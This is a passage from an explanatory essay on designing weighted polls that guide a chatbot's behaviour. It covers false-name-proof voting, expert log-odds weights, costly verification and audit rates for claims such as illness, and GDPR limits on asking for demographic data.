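Some people's opinion of one feature depends on which others are included. A participant might want the chatbot to give dosages only if it also warns about side effects. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that when voters may have any such preferences, no rule can provide the two protections and also meet three further conditions: any combination of features can win, the rule uses only each voter's favourite combination, and it treats the features alike.

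All these results assume that extra votes cost nothing. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) drop this assumption in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*. For two options, they find a rule that gives nobody a reason to cast extra votes and whose probability of choosing the majority's favourite approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. But if a group, such as an organised campaign, can share the cost of extra votes, the best rule that resists such groups has a relatively low chance of choosing the majority's favourite.

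### Equal votes and extra accounts

A voting rule must be anonymous to resist false names, but anonymity is not enough, as majority rule shows. Conitzer and Yokoo describe an election in which one person prefers A and two prefer B. The first person opens two more accounts and votes for A from all three, and A wins. Majority rule has two of Bu's three properties, since it is anonymous and, with only two options, nobody can gain by misreporting a preference. It lacks the third, population monotonicity, because a new yes vote can turn a defeat into a victory for those who have already voted yes.

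In *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin list six conditions for a voting rule, including anonymity, equal treatment of the options, and resistance to individuals or groups who misreport their preferences. Whenever some rule satisfies all six, majority rule is the only one that does. This is a strong argument for majority rule if nobody has extra accounts, but none of the six conditions covers voters who do.

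People hold online votes even when fake accounts are easy to create. Conitzer and Yokoo describe the global election for the "New Seven Wonders of the World", in which people needed only an email address to vote online. The organisers also sold additional votes, although opening another email account was much cheaper.

In the medication poll, equal weights would remove the whole reward for a false tick, but a sybil attack would still be possible. A yes voter would need 1,841 extra accounts to overturn the no side's lead of 1,840 votes, compared with 272 under fivefold weights and no checks. At the earlier price of 50 cents per account, the attack would cost about \$920 instead of less than \$140, or about seven times as much.

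### Manipulation and equal standing

The theorems show that without identity checks, a designer cannot have both unequal weights and resistance to false names. They do not explain why people value equal votes, and they do not give a strong practical reason for using them, because almost anyone who wants equal votes will use something like majority rule, which does not resist false names either. A designer who accepts that weakness in majority rule cannot reject unequal weights for having it too.

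A simpler argument about manipulation still holds. If no status earns extra weight, nobody can gain by claiming one falsely. The example of the public figure on X supports this argument, because the impostor gains only from the special influence attached to a name. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, mention two other practical reasons for anonymous rules, simplicity and confidentiality. Committee members may want to keep their votes confidential when a proposal is unpopular, for example.

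The argument from equal standing is that a healthy participant should not count for a fifth of a patient, even if the patient really is ill. Perfect medical checks would answer the objection about manipulation but not this one. Conversely, someone may agree with Bachmann and colleagues that people whom a system affects more may deserve more consideration, and still oppose extra weight in a poll where nobody checks who is ill. A developer that gives up weighting only because of impostors should reconsider when it finds a reliable way to check, but one that believes in equal standing has no reason to.

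### The best weights for experts

Equal votes have a cost when some people are more likely than others to be right. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Nitzan and Paroush considered people who share the same objective but differ in their ability to find the best way to achieve it. If person $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, the best weight for that person is

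$$w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The fraction gives the odds that the person is right, so these are called log-odds weights. The formula follows from the rules of probability. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be correct, and a judge who is right 90 percent of the time favours the first. The odds are now 9 to 1 for the first answer. Two other judges, each right 60 percent of the time, favour the second. Each of their votes divides the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which leaves them at 4 to 1 for the first answer, so the group should side with the lone expert. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the group can do the calculation by adding up weighted votes.

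With natural logarithms, the expert has a weight of 2.20 and each of the others 0.41, so the expert can outvote five of them but not six. In the three-person group, the expert always decides, and the group is right 90 percent of the time. Under majority rule, the group is right if the expert and at least one other judge are right, or if the expert is wrong and both others are right. The probability is

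$$0.9\times 0.84+0.1\times 0.36=0.792.$$

Equal votes therefore lower the group's accuracy from 90 to 79.2 percent.

Weaker judges can make a group more accurate. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives an example in which two judges are right 90 percent of the time and three are right 60 percent of the time. A simple majority of the five would be right 87.7 percent of the time, less often than one of the best judges alone. With the best weights, the group is right 92.7 percent of the time, because the three weaker judges break the tie when the two strong ones disagree.

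Small differences in skill may not justify unequal votes. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, three judges are right 60, 65 and 70 percent of the time. Their log-odds weights differ, but any two of them outvote the third, so the weighted rule always gives the same result as a simple majority. *One person, one weight* concludes that optimal weighting almost always leads to the same decision as a simple majority.

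A large group can also make up for its members' lack of skill. A majority of 101 independent judges who are each right 60 percent of the time is right about 98 percent of the time, so an expert can add little. Weighting by expertise therefore matters most on small panels. It can still help in a poll of 10,000 people, because people often share misconceptions, and then their errors are not independent.

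The standard case for expert weights depends on strong assumptions. In *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), Strnad applies related mathematics to online organisations whose members vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. He warns that the framework is extremely limited. It requires a question with one correct answer, and voters who know exactly how reliable their information is. It also requires everyone to want the correct answer. Strnad points out that this excludes malicious participants, so the case for expert weights doesn't account for people who would abuse them.

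Extra accounts also violate the independence assumption. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time, and says so honestly, can use six accounts to outvote the 90 percent expert. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters whose judgments depend on one another into blocs, working out each bloc's accuracy, and weighting the blocs by log-odds. Six accounts with one owner would then count as a single 60 percent judge, but the developer would first have to find out that they had the same owner.

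Developers also rarely know how accurate people are. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) shows that when developers base weights on estimates from each person's record alone, with no prior assumptions about skill, no single rule is optimal.

### How many claims must be true

A developer that gives weight to unchecked claims does not know whether the expert in the three-person group is real. If the claimed expert is right only 60 percent of the time, like the other two members, a group that follows this person will also be right 60 percent of the time. A majority vote of the three would be right 64.8 percent of the time.

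A true claim makes weighting 10.8 points better than equal votes, and a false one makes it 4.8 points worse. If a fraction $t$ of such claims are true, weighting pays when

$$10.8\,t>4.8\,(1-t),$$

which means that $t$ must be more than about 31 percent.

This assumes that impostors try to give the right answer. Someone who lies to gain influence may always push for the same answer, whatever the facts. If each answer is equally likely to be correct, that person is right half the time. An impostor who knows the correct answer and wants the group to choose the other one always votes for the wrong one. The table gives, as percentages, the group's accuracy when the claim is false and the share of true claims above which weighted votes do better than equal votes.

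| Impostor's accuracy | Group's accuracy with equal votes | Group's accuracy if the claimant decides | Share of claims that must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 64.8 | 60 | 31 |
| 50 | 60 | 50 | 48 |
| 0 | 36 | 0 | 77 |

With a 5 percent rate of lying, only 29 percent of the claims in the medication poll were true, which is below even the threshold in the first row. Groups of other sizes or skill levels would have different thresholds, but a designer can calculate them the same way.

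If the developer doubts claims of expertise, they can reduce the extra weight instead of removing it, and can estimate by how much. If a claimant has a 29 percent chance of being an expert who is right 90 percent of the time, and is otherwise an ordinary participant who is right 60 percent of the time, they will be right 68.7 percent of the time on average. The log-odds formula then gives them about 1.9 times the weight of an ordinary participant, while a confirmed expert would get 5.4 times. The reduced weight is still too high if impostors are less accurate than ordinary participants, or if many of them push the same answer.

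### When everyone wants the same answer

Overclaiming would be a smaller problem if all participants had the same goal. In the three-person group, a member who is right 60 percent of the time and poses as an expert lowers the chance of a correct answer from 64.8 to 60 percent, so nobody who wants the group to be right would knowingly do it. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich study committees whose members share a goal, such as a medical panel deciding whether a patient needs surgery. They prove that under the best weighted rule, it is rational for members to vote their true opinions. They also note that members with common preferences have no motive to misrepresent their information to one another.

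When votes are equal, a committee can sometimes make better decisions if some members don't vote honestly. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich describe a committee with one member who is always right and two who are each right two thirds of the time. If all three vote honestly, the majority is wrong only when both weaker members are wrong, so it is right 8/9 of the time. But if the weaker members agree that one will always vote yes and the other always no, their votes cancel and the expert decides, so the committee is never wrong. A group with common goals may therefore be able to use its expertise without formal weights, provided its members know who the expert is.

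Strnad favours a more direct method, partial abstention, in which people choose how many of their votes to cast. If everyone starts with 100 votes, the 90 percent judge could cast all of them and each 60 percent judge about 18, which reproduces the log-odds weights without anyone having to claim a special status.

Partial abstention would not protect the medication poll, however, because it relies on the same goodwill as unverified claims of illness. If healthy participants each cast 20 of their 100 votes and patients cast all of theirs, patients would again have five times the weight. But a healthy person could cast all 100 and, without lying, have as much influence as one who falsely ticked the illness box.

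Even when people share goals, they can be wrong about their own ability, and the group may have trouble judging it. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich distinguish opinions based on facts from those based on intuition or experience. Members can share facts before the vote so that others can judge how good the information is, but the group can judge intuition only by reputation or credentials. A pharmacist who knows of a dangerous drug interaction can explain it, so the developer could ask for explanations and give less weight to job titles.

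### The cost of ignoring stakes

Even if there is no correct answer, equal votes can reduce welfare, because some people care much more than others about the result. Azrieli's *The price of 'one person, one vote'* defines this loss as the welfare given up by requiring a yes-or-no voting rule to treat everyone alike. It covers differences in stakes as well as information.

Suppose one of three people has five units of welfare at stake and the other two have one each. Each is equally likely to want yes or no, independently of the others. Under majority rule, each person gets what they want three quarters of the time, so the expected welfare is three quarters of seven units, or 5.25. If the person with the large stake decides, that person always gets five units and the others get what they want half the time, so the expected welfare is six units. Equal votes therefore lose 12.5 percent of the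 best possible expected welfare. The loss would be 21 percent if the large stake were 20 units, and zero if it were two.

In the medication poll, equal votes may also produce the same result as perfectly chosen weights. Yes leads by 120 votes among patients, and no leads by 1,960 among healthy people. Weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's stake changes the result only if the decision matters more than 16 times as much to a patient as to a healthy participant. If participants are honest, the fivefold multiplier would not change the result either.

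Suppose the decision matters 25 times as much to patients, and the developer sets the multiplier at 25. If everyone is honest, yes now wins by 7,920 units to 6,880. But a multiplier large enough to change the result also lets a few false claims reverse it. Here it would take 44 false ticks by no voters, less than 1 percent of the healthy participants who vote no. The 490 impostors would reverse the result even if their opinions were ordinary, and no would win by 13,936 units to 12,624. With that many impostors, yes would need a multiplier of 85 to win.

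An anonymous rule can take into account how much people care. In *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025) study rules where participants report how strongly they prefer one option, and swapping reports between people never changes the result. With two voters, a simple majority rule always gives the highest expected welfare. With three or more, a rule that uses the strength of preferences sometimes does better than any rule that only counts votes for each side.

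The medication poll could drop the question about illness and instead ask everyone to rate how much the decision matters to them. Patients could then count for more, and so could a healthy person who cares for a sick parent. But if the developer multiplied each vote by its rating, anyone could exaggerate, and the campaigner who would have ticked the illness box might have the strongest reason to do so.

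## Choosing which claims to check

A developer who suspects that people are exaggerating can ask them for proof. Checks take time and money, and asking for medical proof also takes away some of the patients' privacy. In the medication poll, 690 people say they have the illness. The developer wants to check only some of them, without giving anyone a reason to lie.

### Checking only the claims that change the result

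Economists call this problem costly verification. *Costly verification in collective decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) models a choice between a new policy and the status quo. Each participant's private information is represented by a number, which is higher the more the information favours the policy and negative if the information counts against it. Ideally, the organiser would adopt the policy whenever the numbers add up to more than zero. But participants care only about getting their preferred decision, so they may exaggerate. The organiser cannot pay or fine them, but can learn anyone's true number by paying for a check.

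Erlanson and Kleiner prove that the best rule, after subtracting the cost of checks, lets people choose between a plain vote and a specific claim. A plain vote gets a default weight. A claim gets the number claimed, minus the cost of checking it. For a supporter whose true number is $t$, with a default weight of $\omega$ and a checking cost of $c$, the weight is

$$w(t)=\begin{cases}\omega & \text{if } t\le \omega+c,\\ t-c & \text{if } t>\omega+c.\end{cases}$$

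Opponents' weights are negative and come from a mirror-image formula. The organiser adds up the weights and then checks only decisive claims. A claim is decisive if the claimant gets the decision they want and would not have got it with a plain vote.

In an invented example, the default weights are 2 for supporters and −2 for opponents, and a check costs 1. One supporter claims 6, which counts as 5, and two opponents cast plain votes. The total is 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, so the policy passes. If the supporter had cast a plain vote, the total would have been −2 and the policy would have failed. The claim is decisive, so the organiser checks it.

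If a second supporter who casts a plain vote replaces one of the opponents, the total is 5 with the claim and 2 without it. The policy passes either way, so the organiser doesn't need to know whether the claim is true.

Nobody gains by lying. Suppose the supporter's true number is only 1. A false claim of 6 matters only if it changes the decision, and in that case the organiser checks it, discovers the lie and keeps the status quo, which is what would have happened if the supporter had been honest. This holds whatever the other participants' numbers are, as long as they report them honestly. Erlanson and Kleiner also prove that relying on participants' uncertainty about one another would not let the organiser make fewer checks.

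The default weights save money by reducing how often the organiser has to check claims. A supporter with a true number of 1 gets a weight of 2, which is more than their information justifies. This generous default reduces what people with weak cases gain from exaggerating, and they have the most to gain. The organiser must check a claim with a probability at least equal to the claimant's chance of getting the decision they want minus the same chance for the worst-placed person on their side. If a strong claim succeeds 70 percent of the time and the weakest supporters get their way 40 percent of the time, the organiser must check the strong claim in at least 30 percent of cases. Raising the weakest supporters' chance to 50 percent reduces this to 20 percent. The higher default makes the decision less accurate for a few people with weak cases, but lets the organiser check everybody else's claims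 less often.

The organiser subtracts the checking cost because a decisive claim always leads to a check. Suppose the supporter facing two opponents claims 4.5. If the claim counted in full, the total would be 0.5 and the policy would pass, but the organiser would have to pay 1 for a check to get a policy worth only 0.5. Subtracting the checking cost brings the total to −0.5, so the policy fails and no check is needed.

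For two participants, Erlanson and Kleiner give an equation for the best default weight. It sets the average weight of a supporter equal to the average of supporters' true numbers:

$$E[t]=E[\max(\omega,\,t-c)].$$

If supporters' numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the smallest claim worth making is $\sqrt{20c}$. The table shows this value for different checking costs.

| Cost of a check | Default weight | Smallest claim worth making | Supporters who cast a plain vote (percent) |
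|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.66 | 3.16 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.47 | 4.47 | 45 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 6.32 | 63 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 100 |

As checks become more expensive, fewer people make claims. Once a check costs as much as the average supporter's number, nobody makes one, and the rule becomes an ordinary vote with fixed weights.

Erlanson and Kleiner apply their results to the European Commission, which reviews large mergers and asks companies to document any gains in efficiency. They suggest the Commission might do better by assuming a standard gain when companies provide no documents, and by discounting claims that are expensive to verify. It should also work out which claims are decisive before checking any.

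The rule requires the organiser to keep checking claims as promised, even though this can look wasteful. If the rule works, everyone is honest and every check confirms the claim. If the organiser then stops checking to save money, people have a reason to lie in the next vote.

### Many claims that decide together

In a poll of 10,000 people, a single claim rarely decides the result. If the 490 impostors in the medication poll all vote yes, the yes side wins by 6,680 units to 6,080. Removing one claimant's four extra units still leaves the yes side 596 ahead. A developer who followed the rule literally would therefore check nobody, even though the yes side would have lost without the false claims.

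The theorem does not rule this out, because it shows only that honesty is a participant's best choice when the others are honest. Once hundreds of people on the winning side are lying, no single lie is decisive and none of the liars risks being checked.

The developer can adapt the idea by treating the winning side's claims as a group and recounting the votes without their extra weight. Here the yes side would drop to 4,080 units and lose, so its claims together decide the result. It has 650 claimants, and its lead disappears if 150 of them, or 23 percent, are impostors. If the developer checks 50 of the 650 at random, about 38 will be impostors, compared with about 12 if the rate were 23 percent. That difference is enough to show that the yes side won because of false claims. The developer can then check the remaining claims or count everyone equally.

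Sometimes the recount shows that no checks are needed. If nobody lies, or if all 490 impostors vote no, the no side still wins without its claimants' extra weight.

This method works only for a developer who just needs to know which side won. A developer who trains a chatbot to reflect the percentages for and against has a harder problem, because every false claim changes the percentages a little. Erlanson and Kleiner consider a related case, in which the organiser chooses how much of a public good to provide, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a single participant who always wants more, the organiser does best to check claims at random. Suppose the lowest claim would lead the organiser to provide 0.2 and a higher claim 0.5. The organiser should then check the higher claim with a probability of $1-0.2/0.5$, or 60 percent. They leave the case of several participants unsolved.

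### How many claims to check at random

Random checks can also deter people who care about their own weight, whether or not it changes the result. Let $q$ be the chance that the developer checks a claim, $g$ what a liar gains if nobody finds out, and $L$ what a liar loses if the developer does. If checks always expose lies, lying doesn't pay when

$$(1-q)\,g\le qL,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q\ge\frac{g}{g+L}.$$

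In the medication poll, a false tick raises a person's weight from one to five, so $g$ is 4. If the only penalty is losing one's ballot, $L$ is 1, and the developer has to check at least 80 percent of the claims.

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik's *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a version of this condition for social services such as housing for homeless people. In their model, applicants caught lying lose the benefit and pay a fine. If the fine is $c$ times the value of the benefit, checking a fraction $1/(1+c)$ of the successful applicants is enough to keep everyone honest. The agency has to check all of them if there is no fine, and half if the fine equals the value of the benefit. The researchers also prove that an agency that never checks can make honesty the best choice only by ignoring what applicants say about themselves.

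The number of checks depends on how many people make a claim, which the developer may not know in advance. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an organiser with a limited number of checks. With too few checks, everyone making the highest claim is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to stop. The table applies the paper's condition to the medication poll. The last row assumes that there is a poll every month and that a liar excluded for a year loses 12 ordinary votes.

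| What a caught liar loses | Claims to check (percent) | Checks if only the 200 patients claim | Checks if all 10,000 participants claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the extra weight | 100 | 200 | 10,000 |
| This ballot | 80 | 160 | 8,000 |
| This ballot and the next 11 | 25 | 50 | 2,500 |

If losing the ballot is the only penalty, a budget of 160 checks is enough for an honest group but not for a dishonest one. When all 10,000 participants tick the box, each has a 1.6 percent chance of being checked, so nobody has a reason to stop. A developer with a budget of more than 8,000 checks could threaten to use them all if too many claims came in. If participants believed the threat, the developer would need to make only about 160.

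Das and colleagues assume that people lie whenever they would gain from it, so small changes in the rate of checking can have large effects. In one of their examples, everyone who could gain by lying does so if the organiser checks fewer than 25 percent of the high claims, and nobody does if the organiser checks more. Real people vary more. In the flu vaccination experiment, fewer than a quarter of ineligible people lied even though nobody checked. The table therefore shows how many checks the developer needs if participants lie whenever they would gain from it. Fewer checks could be enough in a poll with more honest participants.

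A developer can check fewer claims if the penalties are heavier. Das and colleagues mention that China's export control authority fines companies between five and ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export. If the penalty for a false tick were ten times the weight claimed, the developer would need to check only 8 percent of claims. A developer can't take away weight that people don't have, but it can withhold the fee if it pays participants. Most people would probably rather keep \$5 than have four more units of weight out of more than 10,000. The threat would be less effective against a campaigner who cares about the result.

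If the developer checks claims while the poll is still open, a liar who fails a check can open another account and vote again. If new accounts are free, the liar loses nothing, so $L$ is zero and the developer has to check every claim. Otherwise, $L$ is the cost of a replacement account. If that cost equals what half a unit of weight is worth to the liar, $L$ is 0.5 and the developer has to check 89 percent of claims. Waiting until the poll has closed raises $L$ to 1 again, because it is then too late to vote from a new account.

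Estornell and colleagues prove that when everyone who qualifies gets the benefit, the best policy is usually to check all suspicious claims at the same rate, even if some look less plausible than others. A claim is suspicious if the person could have gained by making it falsely. If a developer checked older people's claims of illness less often because more of them really are ill, healthy older people would have more reason to lie. The developer should skip people whose claims cannot be false, such as patients recruited through a clinic, and always check a claim that cannot be true.

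In *Combatting Misreporting Fraud in Government Benefits Programs*, Jalota, Tsao and Pavone (2024) prove that audits with a well-chosen budget can reduce excess payments by enough to cover their own cost, and they support this with a case study of federal transit benefits in Washington, D.C. In the medication poll, a false tick costs the developer no money directly, so the developer has to decide how much avoiding a wrong decision is worth.

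### More places than checks

When claimants compete for jobs or seats rather than votes, a lottery can partly replace checks. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) studies an organiser who has more places to give out than claims they can check, as an immigration office might with work permits. Under the best rule, the organiser awards some places to the applicants with the highest claims, checks a random selection of these winners, and gives out the remaining places by lottery. Weaker applicants then have a chance of getting a place without lying.

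Suppose an AI company has 100 jobs for annotators and can make 40 checks. It hires everyone who claims a medical degree, checks 40 of them at random, and raffles the remaining jobs among the other applicants. If 70 real doctors and one impostor claim a degree, the impostor has a 31/71, or 44 percent, chance of escaping a check. With 60 other applicants, an honest one has a 50 percent chance in the raffle and does better by telling the truth, but with 100 the chance is only 30 percent and an applicant is more likely to get a job by lying.

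The company therefore has to set the number of merit places without knowing exactly who will apply. Erlanson and Kleiner's rule makes honesty the best choice on average, given what applicants expect about one another. But a weak applicant who learned that strong applicants would fill every place would have a reason to lie. This guarantee is weaker than the one in their voting model, where honesty is best whatever the other participants' true numbers are.

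### Checks that miss lies

All these calculations assume that a check always exposes a lie. If it does so only with probability $p$, the chance of catching a liar falls from $q$ to $qp$, and the condition becomes

$$qp\ge\frac{g}{g+L}.$$

For the medication poll, the right side is 0.8 if people caught lying lose their ballots. If a check misses more than one false claim in five, the developer cannot deter people from lying for a fivefold weight, even by checking everyone. For a multiplier $m$, an undetected lie gains $m-1$ and a detected one loses 1, so the largest multiplier at which checks can deter lying is $1/(1-p)$.

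| False claims that a check exposes (percent) | Largest multiplier the checks can protect | Fivefold claims to check (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | impossible |
| 80 | 5 | 100 |
| 90 | 10 | 89 |
| 95 | 20 | 84 |

Erlanson and Kleiner find the same limit in an extension of their voting model. If a check exposes a lie with probability $p$, no participant's chance of getting the decision they want can be more than $1/(1-p)$ times that of the worst-placed person on the same side. The best rule may therefore have to cap the weight of very strong claims. In an evenly balanced vote, the cap does not matter if $p$ is above one half, because everyone gets the decision they want at least half the time and nobody's chance can be more than double that.

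Checking only decisive claims is also no longer enough when checks can miss lies. In the example with two opponents, a supporter who falsely claims 6 gets the policy if the check misses the lie and the status quo if it catches it. Honesty would also have led to the status quo, so the lie can only help the supporter. To make lying risky, the organiser must sometimes check claims that are not decisive and reject the policy if one is false, even though the policy would have passed without that claim.

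Such a penalty would be hard to defend in a public poll, where it would punish thousands of honest voters for one person's lie. It could also invite sabotage, because an opponent could vote yes, make a false claim and hope to fail the check. This doesn't work in Erlanson and Kleiner's model, where a successful check also reveals which decision the liar really wants. A missing doctor's letter doesn't reveal that, so the developer would do better to take away the liar's ballot.

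Penalties may be limited even when the organiser discovers every lie. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies an organiser who awards a single prize and later learns whether the winner deserved it, but can take back only a fraction $c$ of its value. For example, an annotator who gets a job with a false medical degree and is fired halfway through the contract keeps half the pay. If the highest claim always won the prize, everyone would make the highest claim, and the organiser might as well choose at random.

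To keep applicants honest, the organiser must make the strongest applicant no more than $1/(1-c)$ times as likely to win as the weakest. If a liar keeps half the pay, this limit is two. When there are many applicants, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold, adds a random selection of those below it, and draws the winner by lot. These results are about a prize and not a vote, but the limit has the same form as the one for imperfect checks, because in both cases a liar can expect to keep part of the gain.

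Checks can also reject honest people, which these models leave out. Suppose the developer checks all 690 claimants, and the check exposes 90 percent of impostors but also rejects 10 percent of patients. It then accepts 49 of the 490 impostors and 180 of the 200 patients, so genuine patients rise from 29 percent of all claimants to 79 percent of those accepted. But if everyone who fails the check loses their ballot, the 20 rejected patients have no vote and would have been better off under equal weights. If the illness were ten times rarer, the same check would accept 18 patients and about 50 impostors, so most accepted claims would still be false.

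The developer could let people who fail the check keep an ordinary vote. That is kinder to patients, but liars then lose nothing if caught, so even a small chance of escaping detection makes a false claim worthwhile. Heavy penalties allow the developer to check fewer people, but they do more harm to each wrongly rejected patient, and cautious patients may not claim.

### Licences, addresses and illnesses

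Erlanson and Kleiner treat the cost and accuracy of a check as known numbers. In practice, both depend on what the developer wants to verify and who holds the evidence. The table compares a common method of checking each of three kinds of status.

| Status | Possible check | Main cost | How an impostor could pass | Who might wrongly fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional licence | Search the regulator's public register | A few minutes of staff time | Give the name of a real professional | People licensed abroad or under a former name |
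| Residence | Post a code to the address | Postage and several days' delay | Get the code from someone who lives there | People who have just moved or have no fixed address |
| Illness | Ask for a doctor's letter | The patient's time, sometimes a fee, and staff time | Forge a letter or borrow a patient's | People who have no diagnosis or cannot get a letter |

Licences are usually the cheapest to check, because many regulators publish registers that anyone can search. But finding a pharmacist called Jane Smith in a register doesn't prove that the participant is her, because an impostor could have found the name there too. The developer could also send a code to her workplace, which catches more impostors but costs more and takes longer.

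A code sent by post is harder to fake than a picture of an electricity bill, which people can edit. But it only proves that the participant can get mail at the address, and they may live elsewhere. A campaign with one helper in the right town could receive codes for many accounts, so the developer should look for addresses that appear unusually often, while allowing for hostels and large households.

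Illness is the hardest of the three to check, because there is no public register to search. The developer can confirm that the doctor who signed a letter exists, but the doctor will not normally discuss a patient without permission. Erlanson and Kleiner assume that checking the same person again reveals nothing new. This is realistic for a good forgery, which may fool a second reader as easily as the first.

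A developer can measure the error rates before choosing a multiplier. Staff could mix 50 forged letters with genuine ones from volunteers whom a clinic has confirmed as patients, and give them all to checkers who don't know which are which. If the checkers catch 45 of the forgeries, the best estimate of $p$ is 90 percent, but with so few letters the true figure could plausibly be from 79 to 96 percent. A fivefold weight needs at least 80 percent, so the test leaves some doubt about whether the checks are accurate enough for it. A fourfold weight needs only 75 percent, which is below the whole range. But real impostors may be better forgers than the developer's staff, in which case the test would overstate $p$.

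## Deciding whether to check demographics

A regulator can confirm a pharmacist's licence, but nobody certifies membership of many of the groups whose voices designers want to strengthen, such as gay or left-wing people. Ethnicity depends partly on how people see themselves, so a checker may have no outside fact to compare a claim with. Some people who could prove that they belong to a group would rather give up the extra voting weight than let a stranger keep a record of their membership.

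### Proof and exposure

The table shows whether members could prove each of six common attributes and what could happen if the proof leaked. These two columns are rough judgments and vary by country. The last column shows whether European law treats the attribute as specially sensitive, according to the list in *What is special category data?*, a guide by Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

| Attribute | Proof that members could give | What exposure could cost | Special category |
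|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Identity document | Usually little | No |
| Residence | Code sent by post, official record | Usually little, but a lot for someone hiding from a violent partner | No |
| Ethnicity | Rarely any | Discrimination, persecution in some countries | Yes |
| Disability | Doctor's letter or benefit record, for people with a diagnosis | Stigma, loss of a job | Usually, as health data |
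| Sexual orientation | None | Rejection by family, violence, prosecution in some countries | Yes |
| Political leaning | None, except for party members | Harassment, arrest under some governments | Yes |

Age and residence are easy to prove and fairly safe to reveal, but sexual orientation is hard to prove and risky to reveal. Checking it by reading someone's messages or questioning their partner would do more harm than most lies in a poll.

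With ethnicity, the developer first has to decide what would make a claim false. If the extra weight is meant to make up for discrimination, how strangers see the person matters. If it is meant to bring in knowledge of a culture, upbringing matters more. Someone can meet one standard and fail the other.

### The attribute people value most

A British study suggests that if designers tried to avoid the problem by using only attributes they can check, they would leave out what people care about most. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, showed people pairs of invented candidates for a citizens' assembly and asked which one would better represent them. The researchers randomly varied the candidates' gender, age, region and other attributes to measure how much each mismatch with the respondent reduced a candidate's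 chance of being picked.

When 1,151 respondents chose members for an assembly on general issues, political party mattered most to them. They then chose members for an assembly on climate change from profiles that showed concern about climate change instead of party, and that concern mattered most. When another 576 people saw both, party came first and climate concern second, ahead of every demographic attribute. Age and region generally came next, while disability made less difference.

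The respondents judged individuals, not whole panels. One said that ethnicity, gender and disability might not matter for representing her or him personally, but that an assembly should still include people from these groups. The study therefore doesn't show that demographic quotas are pointless.

The two attributes that mattered most are nearly impossible to check, because Britain has a secret ballot, most voters belong to no party, and climate concern is an opinion. Organisers could try to get the right mix of opinions indirectly, by setting quotas for attributes that correlate with them. Kalayci and colleagues tested this by drawing 250 panels of 40 people from their respondents under each of several sets of quotas. They measured how far each panel's mix of climate concern differed from that of all the respondents. The second column converts the average differences into seats.

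| Quotas | Members who would have to change for climate concern to match |
|---|---|
| None (random draw) | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic attributes | 3.8 |
| Demographics and party | 3.6 |
| Demographics, party and climate concern | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas did no better than a random draw at balancing opinion on climate, and party quotas added little, although party and climate concern were moderately related. Only a quota on climate concern made a clear difference. But the survey respondents had no reason to lie about their views. An assembly with such a quota would give volunteers a reason to lie, as in the climate panel where a lie raised a volunteer's chance of a seat from 8 to 40 percent. Organisers can either accept that risk or leave the balance of opinion to chance.

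### What Article 9 allows

European Union law also restricts what a developer may ask. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing certain kinds of personal data unless an exception applies. These are data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

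In the medication poll, the tick itself is health data. If the GDPR applies, the developer needs an exception to the ban on processing health data, even if it never checks a claim. Asking for a doctor's letter adds more health data.

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* summarises the exceptions:

- the person's explicit consent
- duties under employment or welfare law
- protecting someone's vital interests
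- some work by non-profit organisations
- data that the person has clearly made public
- legal claims
- a substantial public interest
- providing health care or social care
- protecting public health
- research, statistics or public archives

Some of these exceptions could apply in particular cases. For example, a patient who campaigns openly about an illness has made it public. A university that polls people for research might use the last exception, but a company that uses the answers to decide how its product behaves would have a weaker case.

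For most polls, explicit consent is the obvious choice. It covers only the purposes the developer has specified, so a developer who collects doctors' letters to set weights could not simply reuse them for something else. National or EU law can also rule out consent for some kinds of processing. According to *What are the conditions for processing?*, guidance from the ICO, the British regulator, consent must be freely given, specific and unambiguous, and people must actively opt in.

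A patient who refuses to share medical data gives up four units of weight, which arguably pressures them to agree. Their consent is easier to defend if people who refuse keep an ordinary vote rather than losing their vote altogether.

### Companies that asked for demographic data

Many companies avoid collecting demographic data even where the law might allow it. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people in 26 organisations for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. Most worked on bias in algorithms at technology companies. The interviewees wanted demographic data to test whether products worked equally well for different groups. Nearly all the companies that collected their own data had users' age and gender, but few outside employment, health care and some financial services had data on race.

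Legal teams often refused requests for new demographic data because they were unsure what the law allowed. Some companies also feared that if they found discrimination and did not fix it, the data could become evidence against them in court. Others worried about their reputation, since users who already distrusted a company would wonder why it wanted to know their race.

Users, too, were often reluctant to share demographic information. One social media team asked people whether they would share more of it to help make search results more diverse. Most said no because they suspected the company would use it to decide what to hide from them. One interviewee reported that very few customers in the American financial industry answered optional demographic surveys. Interviewees also often described self-reported data as incomplete or unreliable.

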